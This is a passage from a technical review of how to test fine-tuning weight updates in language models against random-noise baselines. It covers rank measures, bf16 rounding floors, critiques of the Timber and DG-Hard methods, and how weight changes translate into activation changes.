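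The size of the edit and its place in the network don't explain this gap. But the control randomises the direction as well as the columns, so the ranking of columns may have contributed little. Editing random columns along the real direction would test the ranking, and editing the selected columns along random directions would test the direction. The real edits also had a small advantage, because Cui and colleagues chose the edit strength by how well the real edits worked on the same ten concepts, then used that strength for the control.

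### Baselines that are too loose or too tight

Almost anything that isn't noise will beat a baseline that is too loose. Even the difference between two unrelated OLMo 2 checkpoints, described in the first section, was far more concentrated than Gaussian noise.

*Training Specialist LLMs on Your Phone* (2026) presents a training method that adjusts blocks of each weight matrix in coordinates based on their singular values. In eight matrices of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an update learned on an arithmetic puzzle turned the leading singular vectors by 37°. A random rescaling of the blocks with the same norm turned them by 33°, so most of the rotation comes from the form of the update, and what the model learned accounts for at most 4°. Dense noise of the same norm turned them by only 10°, so using it as the only baseline might have suggested that the puzzle had reorganised the matrices.

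*DV-Lens* contains another case, about weights rather than updates. Cui and colleagues group each matrix's columns by their estimated effect on output words and measure how much of the weights the group averages fail to reproduce. Across 48 models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.904 with benchmark performance. When they assigned the columns at random to groups of the same sizes, the correlation averaged 0.216 and none of the 128 assignments reached 0.904, which shows that the grouping matters. But grouping the columns by their raw weights gave 0.800. The 95% interval for the difference between the two groupings' correlations runs from −0.023 to 0.311, so the evidence that estimated effects work better than raw weights is weak.

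Honarvar ran a loose and a tighter control in the same experiment. A small language model with 13,472 weights learned to complete repeated patterns. Honarvar then trained it again from the same start, removing from every gradient its component along the five directions that most influenced the output. After 7,000 steps, accuracy on new sequences was 38.6%, compared with 95.7% for normal training. Removing five shuffled versions of those directions had no visible effect (95.8%), but this is a loose control because five random directions out of 13,472 usually contain very little of any gradient. The tighter control removed five other directions along which the weights had moved by similar amounts in the original run. Accuracy then averaged 87.0%, with a wide spread between runs, so removing the most influential directions lowered accuracy more than the tighter control did.

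A baseline matches the update too closely if the noise retains the effect being tested. Spectrum-matched noise has the same stable rank as the update, so it cannot test a claim about stable rank. For the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, the measure would be 0.097 for both the update and the spectrum-matched noise, although it is 0.434 for Gaussian noise. Replacing U alone could not test whether an update changes a layer's output by an unusual amount. These cases are easy to recognise because the measure is the same in every random draw.

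Partial overlap between what a baseline preserves and what is being measured is harder to spot. If most of an update's energy is in one column, the same is true of every sign-flipped version, so they all have a stable rank close to 1. The gap between the update and the baseline is then small even though the update has a strong direction, because the column norms already account for it. Adding a baseline that preserves less, such as Gaussian noise, would reveal the concentration, and the two results together would show where it comes from.

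### Numerical precision

The number format used to store weights also affects an update. Many released models use bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so 0.02 and 0.02005 round to the same value. In general, rounding removes any change smaller than half the gap between neighbouring numbers. Half the gap is between 0.2% and 0.4% of the weight.

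This can stop training from changing a weight at all. Altaf used a learning rate of 0.00002, at which the optimizer typically moves a weight by no more than about 0.00002 per step. A weight of 0.02 stored in bf16 could receive the same push at every step and never change. In Altaf's first runs, which stored the weights in bf16, 77–98% of them never changed, and the measured update was an artefact of rounding. The later runs kept the weights in 32-bit precision, and at most about one in 100,000 stayed the same.

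For released models, the damage to precision has already happened. The stored update is the true one plus a matrix of rounding errors, R, from the two checkpoints. Altaf estimates the possible effect as follows:

1. For each weight, draw a random rounding error of up to half a bf16 gap, separately for the checkpoint before and the one after.
2. Subtract one set of errors from the other to get a simulated R.
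3. Take the largest singular value of R. This is the rounding floor.
4. Count the share of the stored update's singular values that exceed it.

The last step relies on Weyl's inequality, which guarantees that adding R can raise any singular value by at most σ₁(R). A direction absent from the true update therefore cannot end up above the floor. For an 896 × 896 matrix whose weights were all about 0.02, the floor would be about 0.003. A direction below the floor may still be real, but its strength alone can't show that it is.

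The simulation assumes that the two rounding errors are independent, but they are not when a weight barely moves. Both checkpoints often store such a weight as the same number, which makes its entry in the update exactly zero. Altaf therefore counts the zeros as a direct sign of rounding. The table shows both checks for some of the released models.

| Update | Size relative to weights | Directions above floor | Entries exactly zero |
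| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 156% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 12.7% | 99% | 1.5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, instruction-tuned | 6.2% | 91% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 1.2% | 78% | 14.0% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO stage | 0.4% | 13% | 38.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B, RL stage | 0.3% | 3% | 51.6% |

The last two rows are late training stages of OLMo 2. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and RL (reinforcement learning) trains it on rewards for its own answers. Only 13% of the directions in the DPO update and 3% in the RL update rise above the rounding floor, but their threshold counts are 91% and 92%, so much of what those counts include may be rounding error. Rounding affects stable rank less because it mostly adds many weak directions. Altaf still draws no conclusion about preference training from these two updates.

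Gaussian noise in high precision has practically no zeros and no rounding error, so comparing it with the OLMo 2 RL update would mix the effects of training with those of storage. To separate them, a researcher can add the noise to the stored weights, round the sum to bf16, subtract the stored weights and measure the difference. If rounding has changed the norm, the researcher needs to rescale the noise and repeat these steps. The same check is useful for any small edit. When Altaf shrank an update very slightly and stored the model in bf16, the rounding error was 88% as large as the intended edit.

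*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer Across Finite Isomorphic Symbolic Domains* (2026) applied a much stricter rule to changes in activations. It accepted a random control only if its norm was identical to that of the real change when both were stored as 16-bit numbers, so the norms could differ by at most about 0.1% before rounding. It also included changes that should do nothing, such as adding zero or replacing an activation with itself, to check that the procedure didn't alter the output on its own. The equivalent for weights is to add a zero update, save and reload the model, and confirm that every measure is unchanged.

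## What the comparison shows in the weights

Altaf computed five rank measures on the same fine-tuning updates and found that their distance from noise ranged from 2% to 78% within one model. Three are the threshold count, effective rank and stable rank from the first section. The fourth is the energy rank, which Biderman and colleagues used. It is the smallest number of directions that together hold 90% of the update's energy. The fifth, the participation ratio, is 1/Σp², where p is each direction's share of the energy.

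The table covers two models fine-tuned on 10,000 instruction examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, which has 360 million weights. Each value is a share of the maximum rank, averaged over the attention and MLP matrices. The noise is the difference between two random initialisations.

| Measure | Qwen2.5 update | Qwen2.5 noise | Gap | SmolLM2 update | SmolLM2 noise | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
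| Threshold count (1%) | 0.973 | 0.996 | 2% | 0.951 | 0.996 | 5% |
| Effective rank | 0.816 | 0.928 | 12% | 0.755 | 0.908 | 17% |
| Energy rank | 0.541 | 0.716 | 24% | 0.439 | 0.659 | 33% |
| Participation ratio | 0.381 | 0.754 | 49% | 0.145 | 0.668 | 78% |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.436 | 78% | 0.025 | 0.354 | 93% |

Most of the spread between the measures is a matter of arithmetic.

### Why the gap depends on the measure

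Three of the measures belong to one family, the Rényi effective ranks (the threshold count only loosely). If pᵢ is the share of energy in direction i, the effective rank of order α is

R_α = (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α))

A higher order α gives more weight to the strong directions, because raising the shares to a high power makes the small ones negligible. The outer exponent converts the sum into a number of directions, so k equally strong directions give R_α = k at every order. Order 0 counts the nonzero directions, and the threshold count includes only those above a cut-off. Order 2 is the participation ratio. As α goes to infinity, only the largest share matters, and R_α approaches 1/p₁, the stable rank.

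A matrix might have 100 directions, with five holding 8% of the energy each and the other 95 splitting the remaining 60% equally. Its effective rank would be 100, 57, 28, 14 and 12.5 at orders 0, 1, 2, 8 and infinity. A matrix with 100 equally strong directions has an effective rank of 100 at every order, so the gap between the two grows from 0 to 88% as the order rises. Most of that growth comes before order 8, about where Altaf's measured gaps also level off.

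The effective rank that most papers report is not quite part of this family, because it uses each direction's share of the summed singular values instead of its share of the energy. This makes the differences between directions smaller. In the example, a strong direction has 13 times the energy of a weak one but only 3.6 times the singular value. The effective rank is therefore 92, a gap of 8%, while the same entropy formula applied to energy gives 57.

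Any spectrum whose largest singular values stand out more than they do in noise will produce this pattern, so Altaf treats the growing gap more as a warning about the choice of measure than as a finding. The cut-off for the threshold count is just as arbitrary. If the count includes only singular values above 10% of the largest, instead of 1%, the Qwen2.5 update's count is 18% below that of noise instead of 2%, and the SmolLM2 update's is 52% below.

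This also helps resolve the disagreement between Ryu and colleagues and Biderman and colleagues. The Marchenko–Pastur law implies that a Gaussian matrix of the same shape as Biderman and colleagues' example needs about 2,090 directions to capture 90% of its energy, while their update needed 1,500 or more. If the count was close to 1,500, the update needed 28% fewer directions than the random matrix, which is well within the range Altaf found with the same measure.

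### Where the noise values come from

The formula for the stable rank of noise, mn/(√m + √n)², rests on the estimate that the largest singular value of an m × n Gaussian matrix G is about √m + √n when its entries have variance 1. That value is the maximum of uᵀGv over all output directions u and input directions v of length 1. For one fixed pair, uᵀGv is a single Gaussian number with a typical size of 1, and the maximum is large only because there are so many pairs to choose from. A standard inequality for Gaussian variables shows that the average of this maximum is at most the average of the maximum of

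g·u + h·v

where g and h are Gaussian vectors with m and n entries. The best u points along g and the best v along h, so this second maximum is the length of g plus the length of h, or about √m + √n. The Bai–Yin theorem adds that large matrices come close to this bound.

Divided by the maximum rank, the formula becomes 1/(1 + √β)², where β is the shorter side of the matrix divided by the longer one. For noise, the fourth powers of the singular values add up to about mn(m + n), so the participation ratio is mn/(m + n), or 1/(1 + β) of the maximum. Averaged over the seven matrix types in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the two formulas give 0.43 and 0.75, close to the measured 0.436 and 0.754.

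Both noise values depend only on the shape of the matrix. They are 0.25 and 0.5 for a square matrix and higher for a long thin one, so the raw ranks of square and rectangular matrices are not comparable until each is divided by its noise value.

### Released models

Altaf repeated the measurements on thirteen pairs of released checkpoints with up to 8 billion weights. The last column of the table gives the number of singular values in the update that exceed the largest singular value of a Gaussian matrix with the same shape and norm. This applies Horn's rule from factor analysis to an update.

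| Update | Threshold count | Stable rank | Noise | Times below noise | Directions above noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2-135M, instruction-tuned | 0.971 | 0.086 | 0.354 | 4.1 | 30 |
| SmolLM2-360M, instruction-tuned | 0.964 | 0.039 | 0.356 | 9.1 | 46 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, instruction-tuned | 0.959 | 0.075 | 0.336 | 4.5 | 140 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruction-tuned | 0.990 | 0.280 | 0.434 | 1.6 | 22 |
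| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 0.969 | 0.051 | 0.432 | 8.5 | 100 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.989 | 0.124 | 0.342 | 2.8 | 72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.980 | 0.082 | 0.373 | 4.5 | 243 |
| OLMo 2 1B, instruction stage | 0.939 | 0.080 | 0.336 | 4.2 | 137 |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO stage | 0.908 | 0.012 | 0.336 | 27 | 114 |
| OLMo 2 1B, RL stage | 0.922 | 0.013 | 0.336 | 26 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 0.981 | 0.194 | 0.434 | 2.2 | 44 |
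| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.987 | 0.191 | 0.432 | 2.3 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.990 | 0.200 | 0.432 | 2.2 | 61 |

Every update is more concentrated than noise, but the amount varies widely. (The DPO and RL rows are the two updates that are mostly rounding error.) The odd case is Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose official instruction-tuned version is only 1.6 times below noise, while Altaf's small fine-tune of the same base model is 4.5 times below. Altaf has no explanation for the difference.

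A single outlying direction does not explain the gaps. With the strongest direction removed from each, the Qwen2.5-0.5B fine-tuning update has a stable rank of 0.126, compared with 0.440 for the noise.

Pretrained weights are a stricter baseline than Gaussian noise because training has already given them structure. Their stable rank is 0.178 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.140 in SmolLM2-360M. The instruction updates are well below both values, as are updates from Wikipedia text and from Python code. The exception is the MLP down matrix in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the instruction update and the pretrained weights have about the same stable rank. Scrambled text gives the most concentrated updates, so concentration is not evidence of useful learning.

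These numbers don't depend on where the strong directions point, so Altaf compared the directions themselves by measuring the overlap between the spaces spanned by the 16 strongest output directions of two updates. Two random 16-dimensional spaces among m dimensions overlap by 16/m, which averages 0.04 over the matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.02 over those of SmolLM2-360M. Two instruction fine-tunes with different seeds and different samples of the data overlapped by 0.32 in Qwen and 0.51 in SmolLM2. A good part of the structure is therefore reproducible, although even in SmolLM2 about half of the space spanned by the strongest directions differs between runs.

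### Leading directions in satellite-image models

Turkoglu and colleagues measured the overlap between each matrix's 32 strongest singular directions before and after fine-tuning. They computed their noise baseline for seven Earth-observation models fine-tuned on TimeMatch, a crop-classification task, averaging over 20 draws of norm-matched noise. The results varied by less than 0.01 between draws.

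| Model | Relative change, attention | Overlap, attention | With noise | Overlap, MLP | With noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CROMA | 1.330 | 0.116 | 0.504 | 0.074 | 0.698 |
| DOFA | 0.851 | 0.188 | 0.636 | 0.182 | 0.755 |
| Prithvi-2 | 0.654 | 0.327 | 0.822 | 0.175 | 0.770 |
| SSL4EO-MAE | 0.639 | 0.437 | 0.721 | 0.310 | 0.695 |
| AnySat | 0.845 | 0.217 | 0.517 | 0.224 | 0.474 |
| Presto | 1.429 | 0.715 | 0.595 | 0.759 | 0.703 |
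| Tessera | 0.424 | 0.716 | 0.871 | 0.836 | 0.954 |
| Mean | 0.882 | 0.388 | 0.667 | 0.366 | 0.721 |

Fine-tuning lowers the average overlap in the attention matrices from 1 to 0.388, while random noise of the same size lowers it to 0.667. The size of the update alone would therefore account for slightly more than half of the drop in the attention matrices, and slightly less than half in the MLP matrices. Without the baseline, one could easily attribute the whole drop to relearning.

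The rest of the lost overlap is probably due in large part to how concentrated the update is. In a 1024 × 1024 matrix, the largest singular value of Gaussian noise is 1/16 of its Frobenius norm. An update with a stable rank of 25 has a largest singular value of 1/5 of its norm, so it can push a new direction into the top 32, while noise of equal norm would only perturb the existing ones. If so, the lost overlap and the low rank of the updates are largely two measurements of the same property. Spectrum-matched noise would settle this, because it is as concentrated as the real update but its directions are random relative to the pretrained ones.

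In Presto, by contrast, fine-tuning preserved the leading directions better than noise did. Turkoglu and colleagues attribute this to the model's small width. Presto's matrices are only 128 wide, so 32 directions cover a quarter of the space, and two unrelated sets of 32 overlap by 0.25 by chance. In a model 1024 wide, the chance overlap is 0.03.

That explains why the overlap is high, but not why it is higher than the baseline, since the noise also had 32 directions out of 128. The difference remains after rescaling the attention values so that chance is 0 and full overlap is 1, with 0.62 for the real update and 0.46 for noise. Tessera is also 128 wide, but its overlap is below the noise value, as in the other five models. A better guess is that Presto's update lies partly along directions that were already strong. For example, an update that doubled the weights would have a relative change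 of 1 and an overlap of 1.

Presto's overlap drops by 0.52 when it is measured with 4 directions instead of 32. Four directions make up the same fraction of Presto's width as the directions used for the largest model do of that model's width, but there is no noise value for that setting. Presto's accuracy kept rising at higher learning rates while its overlap fell, so the run in the table had not finished adapting.

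The baseline also changes the comparison between MLP and attention updates. Turkoglu and colleagues found a higher effective rank in MLP updates in all 38 combinations of model and dataset they measured, as Biderman and colleagues had in language models. On TimeMatch, the average is 0.687 for MLP updates and 0.612 for attention updates. But noise also gives a higher value for MLP matrices, 0.968 compared with 0.876, because they are rectangular and attention matrices are mostly square. The MLP updates reach 71% of their noise value and the attention updates 70%, and the MLP percentage is higher in only three of the seven models. In these runs, the difference between the two kinds of block seems to come from the shapes of their matrices.

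The study mainly contrasts satellite-image models, which showed heavy rewriting, with ordinary vision models, which showed hardly any, but it has no random baseline for this comparison. The vision models' leading directions kept an overlap of about 0.99, but their weights also moved by only 5% on average. Random noise of that size might preserve the leading directions just as well.

### Timber and the claim that post-training is superficial

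Post-training is the set of later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. One hypothesis is that it mostly teaches the model a style of answering and leaves its knowledge and skills as they were. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Timber*, looked for evidence of this in the weights of released Llama and Qwen3 models. As Altaf reports it, their argument has two premises:

1. Post-training leaves the effective rank of each weight matrix W almost unchanged, at about 85% of the maximum.
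2. A deep change to the model would have changed it.

The first premise holds up. Altaf measured 0.84 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.86 for Qwen3-8B, and post-training moved these values by 0.13% and 0.06%.

The second premise fails because norm-matched noise also moved the effective rank of W by at most 0.5% in all seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. W is so much larger than the update that its effective rank can change little, whatever the update does to the model. In Qwen3-0.6B, where the update is 12.7% as large as the weights, noise of that size adds only 1.6% to the energy of W and leaves most of the spectrum unchanged.

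Altaf then tested what the noise did to Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level arithmetic word problems.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Change in effective rank of W |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 59.5% | – |
| Base + norm-matched noise, first draw | 4.1% | 0.50% |
| Base + norm-matched noise, second draw | 4.8% | not given |
| Base + spectrum-matched noise | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Instruction-tuned (base + real update) | 64.5% | 0.13% |
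| Instruction-tuned + norm-matched noise | 11.9% | not given |

The noise badly damages the base model's arithmetic but hardly changes the effective rank. Some of the damage comes from rambling, since 29–59% of the noisy models' answers ran into the length limit, compared with 5% of the base model's. But even among the answers they finished, the noisy models got only 7–8% right, compared with 63% for the base model.

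The comparison depends on the test and the prompt format. Judged by perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word), real post-training would look more destructive than noise. On Wikipedia text, noise raised perplexity from 18.1 to 33.1, and the real update raised it to 50.1, because an assistant no longer predicts plain text well. On GSM8K, the base model with the real update scores 64.5% in the format that post-training prepared it for, but just 19.9% under the base model's own prompt, largely because it starts writing long chat-style answers that the length limit cuts off.

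This one clear counterexample is enough to refute the second premise. But noise of matching size may not wreck every model. Qwen3-0.6B had the largest relative change of the seven pairs, while the change in Qwen2.5-1.5B was 1.2%, and noise that small may do little harm. The result also doesn't show that post-training is deep. The real update moved the effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less than noise did, so it has structure, but that has no obvious bearing on how much the model learned.

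Wu and colleagues also built an edit, Timber, based on the update's effective rank. The effective rank sets how many of the update's strongest directions Timber keeps, and Timber shrinks the rest, usually to 20% of their strength. An update's effective rank is close to the value for random noise, so the cut-off is very high. In Qwen3-0.6B, Timber keeps 83% of the directions, which hold 98.9% of the energy, so the edit affects only about 1% of the energy.

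Altaf compared this edit with two others on GSM8K. One halves everything beyond the stable rank instead of the effective rank, which affects 53 times as much energy. The other multiplies each matrix's whole update by one factor, regardless of the spectrum, to make it the same size as after the stable-rank edit. This factor is 0.75 on average. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single answer, and pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight answers is right. Changes are in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

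| Edit | Pass@1 | Change | Pass@8 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.3% | – | 85.1% | – |
| Timber, weak directions × 0.2 | 62.3% | 0.0 (−0.8 to +0.8) | 85.3% | +0.2 (−1.4 to +1.8) |
| Timber, weak directions × 0.5 | 63.1% | +0.7 (0.0 to +1.6) | 85.9% | +0.8 (−0.6 to +2.3) |
| Stable-rank cut-off, × 0.5 | 62.9% | +0.6 (−0.5 to +1.7) | 86.9% | +1.8 (+0.2 to +3.5) |
| Whole update × 0.75 | 65.8% | +3.4 (+2.4 to +4.5) | 87.8% | +2.7 (+1.1 to +4.2) |

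Making the whole update smaller did more good than either spectral edit, so on this benchmark the choice of directions added nothing.

The evidence is weaker on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions on which Wu and colleagues had reported their largest gain for this model, from 23.74% to 28.79%. In Altaf's test, the same edit moved accuracy from 25.9% to 26.9%, with an interval from −2.1 to +4.0 points. This excludes the reported five-point gain under Altaf's conditions, but not a gain of one to three points. Altaf wrote a separate prompt and answer checker and allowed 2,048 tokens per answer, where Wu and colleagues allowed 8,192. Doubling Altaf's limit to 4,096 did not reveal a gain. Wu and colleagues also report improvements in Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Altaf did not test that mode, so the edit may still help there.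 But the GSM8K result removes the reason to expect that it will, since the effective rank of an update mostly reflects what noise would give.

### Is the tail of an update noise?

Timber shrinks the weak directions. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) go further and model every update as a few strong directions that carry the task plus a tail of independent random noise. On this view, the noise builds up over thousands of small training steps, with no gradient signal to remove it, and damages other skills.

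Their repair method, DG-Hard, works on one matrix at a time:

1. Compute the singular values of the update and take their median.
2. Estimate the noise level from the median, on the assumption that nearly all the directions are noise.
3. Delete every direction below a threshold that Gavish and Donoho derived for recovering a signal from noise. For a square matrix it is about 2.86 times the median.
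4. Add what remains of the update to the base weights.

In the one matrix they show in detail, an 8192 × 3072 MLP matrix from Llama-3.2-3B, this keeps 30 directions and deletes 3,042.

Abro and Tahir argue that the deleted part is noise because its singular values fit the Marchenko–Pastur law. They score the fit as 100 minus the largest gap, in percentage points, between the measured and predicted cumulative distributions, and the deleted part scores 94.0. But Gaussian matrices of this size should score above 99, so a six-point gap is much too large to be due to chance. The score is also poor at detecting structure, because 30 directions out of 3,072 can shift a cumulative distribution by only about one point. Like the threshold count, it mostly reflects the number of weak directions. The complete update, strong directions included, scores 93.1.

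Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and tested all 14 models on nine other benchmarks. Fine-tuning had lowered the score by three points or more in 30 cases, and deleting the tail with DG-Hard recovered 80.9% of the loss on average. In the worst case, training on medical questions had cut Qwen's GSM8K accuracy from 93.0% to 1.1%, and DG-Hard recovered 88% of that loss. The models kept 97.3% of their fine-tuned accuracy on the tasks they were trained on. The strong directions were evidently enough for those tasks, and most of the loss on other benchmarks depended on the tail.

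That still doesn't show that the tail is noise. In the 55 cases where fine-tuning had improved an unrelated benchmark, deleting the tail lost about a quarter of the improvement, which is hard to explain if the tail held nothing useful. Much of the repair may also come from making the update smaller. WiSE-FT, an older method that shrinks the whole update by one factor, recovered 76.3% of the losses and kept 97.5% of the task accuracy. DG-Hard kept more of the incidental improvements (73.1% against 55.8%), mainly in Qwen. In Llama, WiSE-FT had the better balance on four of the seven tasks and tied on two.

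Altaf tested two other cut-offs for deleting directions in Qwen3-0.6B, measuring pass@1 on the first 300 GSM8K problems. Deleting the directions beyond the effective rank, which hold 1.1% of the energy, changed pass@1 by +0.5 points (−1.3 to +2.3). Deleting those beyond the stable rank, which hold 59% of the energy, lowered it by 4.2 points (1.4 to 6.9). Part of the apparent conflict over the tail therefore comes from different definitions of where it begins.

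In any case, a harmless deletion is weak evidence that the deleted part was meaningless. Abro and Tahir cite a finding by Yu and colleagues (2024) that fine-tuned models often still work after 90% of an update's entries are removed at random, provided the remaining entries are made ten times larger. This procedure adds a random error with three times the norm of the update. A model that still works after that will also work after many other deletions, whether or not the deleted part was meaningful.

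The GSM8K collapse gives a stronger argument against the noise model. Suppose the tail of the Qwen3-0.6B update, the part beyond the stable rank, were random. The instruction-tuned model would then contain noise with 59% of the update's energy, or 77% of its norm. Adding noise with the full norm cut the base model's GSM8K score from 59.5% to below 5%. Unless the damage sets in abruptly between 77% and 100% of the norm, the instruction-tuned model should score poorly, but it scores 64.5%. Its tail must therefore be arranged so that it does little harm, unlike independent noise. This argument applies to one model with a rather large update. In Abro and Tahir's models, the tail may be small enough that random noise of the same size would be harmless.

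Si, Jiang and Shen (2025), in *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models*, make the broader claim that updates can be "directly derived from Gaussian noise". Their evidence concerns individual matrix entries, not singular values. Histograms of the entries look Gaussian for the weights of nine pretrained models and for updates to LLaMA-7B.

A matrix with almost any structure can have a Gaussian histogram, because a histogram doesn't record where each entry sits in the matrix. The updates compared here came from LoRA-Dash and DoRA, two variants of LoRA, which build an update mainly by multiplying two thin matrices. Each entry of such a product is a sum of many terms, and sums of many terms tend towards a Gaussian whatever the model learned. With 32 terms per entry, the histogram is already hard to tell from a true Gaussian, even though the matrix has a rank of 32 when full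 rank would be in the thousands.

The statistics for the pretrained weights lack a random baseline. Si and colleagues discarded entries more than three standard deviations from the mean, then compared the kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, with the Gaussian value of 3. But a Gaussian trimmed the same way has a kurtosis of 2.83. One of the nine models, LLaVA-NeXT, has this value. The others range from 3.02 to 3.33, so their entries have heavier tails than Gaussian noise.

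In an experiment on DeBERTaV3-base, a model for language-understanding tasks, Si and colleagues added a fixed Gaussian matrix to each weight matrix and trained only one multiplier per matrix, 72 in total. The average score was 78.62, compared with 71.69 for training only the output layer and 88.24 for full fine-tuning. They infer that the learned update resembles noise. But training fitted the multipliers, including their signs, to each task, so the gain over training only the output layer could come from that fitting. Keeping the size of each multiplier and drawing its sign at random would show how much the noise contributes by itself. Si and colleagues acknowledge that noise can't explain all of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and they attribute the remaining gap of roughly ten points to a small number of unusually large entries.

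A direct test of the noise model would be to keep an update's strong directions and replace its tail with Gaussian noise of the same norm. If the tail is noise, the network's scores should stay about the same on the fine-tuned task and on all other tasks.

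## How a weight change becomes an activation change

A weight matrix affects activations only through the inputs it receives. Two updates with the same norm, or even the same singular values, can therefore change a layer's output by very different amounts, so a baseline for activations has to account for the inputs.

### One layer

Suppose norm-matched noise N with Frobenius norm F replaces an m × n update, and the layer receives an input x with n entries. N has mn independent entries, each with variance F²/(mn). Each entry of Nx is a sum of n of them, weighted by the entries of x, so its variance is F²‖x‖²/(mn). Adding up the m outputs gives the mean squared change:

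E‖Nx‖² = F²‖x‖² / n

An update with all of its energy along x changes the output by a vector F times as long as x, so the squared change is F²‖x‖², or n times the value for noise. For an 896 × 896 query matrix in Qwen2.5-0.5B, this update would move the output about 30 times as far as noise of the same norm. An update that acts only along directions perpendicular to x would not change the output.

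A real layer receives many inputs. Their second-moment matrix Σ is the average of xxᵀ. Its trace, trΣ, is the mean squared length of the inputs, which I will call their energy, and vᵀΣv is the part of that energy along a direction v. Averaged over the inputs, the squared change is tr(ΔWΣΔWᵀ) for the update and F²·trΣ/n for the noise. Dividing the first by the second gives the amplification ratio:

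a = n · tr(ΔWΣΔWᵀ) / (F² · trΣ)

When the ratio a is 1, the update moves the output as much as noise of the same size. If the input vectors had no preferred direction, a would be 1 for every update, however concentrated. The maximum of a is n times the share of input energy in the strongest direction. If that direction held 30% of the energy in a layer with 896 inputs, a could reach about 269. Σ is computed without subtracting the mean, so a component that all the input vectors share also counts as a direction.

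The updates A and B from the first section both have a Frobenius norm of 5. A has rows (4, 0) and (0, 3), and every entry of B is 2.5. A third update, B′, has both rows equal to (2.5, −2.5), so it has the same singular values as B but acts on the input direction (1, −1) instead of (1, 1). If half of the inputs are (2, 2) and half are (1, −1), trΣ is 5 and the noise value is 25 × 5 / 2 = 62.5.

| Update | Squared change for (2, 2) | Squared change for (1, −1) | Mean | Amplification ratio |
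| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 25 | 62.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 200 | 0 | 100 | 1.6 |
| B′ | 0 | 50 | 25 | 0.4 |

B reaches the maximum, because the direction (1, 1) holds 80% of the input energy and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

### Why matching the spectrum does not help

B and B′ differ by a factor of four, but their average is 62.5, the same as for Gaussian noise. This holds in general. Spectrum-matched noise is N = U′SV′ᵀ, and U′ doesn't change lengths, so the mean squared change is the sum over all directions i of

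σᵢ² · (vᵢ′ᵀΣvᵢ′)

The input energies along any n perpendicular directions add up to trΣ, so the energy along each random direction, vᵢ′ᵀΣvᵢ′, averages trΣ/n. Weighting these energies by σᵢ², which add up to F², gives an average total of F²·trΣ/n, the same as for Gaussian noise. Matching the spectrum therefore does not correct for an update's alignment with the inputs. This may explain why Gaussian and spectrum-matched noise did about equal damage to Qwen3-0.6B in Altaf's test, since both should change each layer's output by the same amount on average.

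The size of the activation change can vary more between draws of spectrum-matched noise than between draws of Gaussian noise. In the extreme case where all inputs lie along one line, the squared change from 896 × 896 Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 5% of its mean. For spectrum-matched noise, the standard deviation is about 35% of the mean with 16 equally strong directions and about 140% with a single direction.

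Sign-flipped noise preserves some of the alignment. Its average squared change is the sum of ΔWᵢⱼ² · E[xⱼ²] over all entries, so it reflects whether the update's large entries are in columns with large inputs. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) uses a similar sum, with an extra factor for how strongly the next layer responds to each output, to choose which weights to leave untouched in fine-tuning. The sum is exact only if the entries change independently. In a real update they change together, and the difference between the real update's amplification ratio and the sign-flipped value measures the effect of this dependence.

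### What training does to the ratio

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured nearly the same quantity while pretraining language models. Their update alignment is

α = ‖ΔWX‖ / (‖ΔW‖ · ‖X‖)

where the columns of X are the inputs in a batch and all norms are Frobenius norms. Squaring α and multiplying by n gives the amplification ratio. For weights that are random and independent of the inputs, α is 1/√n, so a is 1.

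Gradient descent on a single example gives the other extreme. The gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the error signal at its output, so the step lies exactly along the input and a is n. In a batch of many examples, each output change also includes interference from the others. In the simplified model that Kosson and colleagues use, with independent random examples, working out a on the batch itself gives

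a = 1 + (n − 1)/B

for B examples. Their language models trained on 1,048,576 tokens (words or parts of words) per step, so for a layer with 2,048 inputs this would be just 1.002. Real gradients are correlated, especially early on, and the measured alignment starts high and varies a great deal during training.

The simplified model also assumes inputs without preferred directions. Suppose instead that Σ is uneven but the error signals are still random. The rows of the update are then random mixtures of the inputs, which already favour the strong directions. For a large batch, the ratio becomes

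a = n · tr(Σ²) / (trΣ)²

For the inputs in the table above, this is 2 × 17/25 = 1.36. It is above 1 for any uneven Σ, even though an update made from random error signals has learned nothing. An amplification ratio above 1 is therefore weak evidence of learning. A tighter baseline is noise with the same bias towards the inputs, which a researcher can get by multiplying a Gaussian matrix by the square root of Σ and rescaling the result. (This mimics plain gradient descent. The optimizers that most language models use rescale each weight's gradient separately, which changes the mixture.)

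Kosson and colleagues also relate the output change to the output's original size:

‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = (α_ΔW/α_W) · ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖

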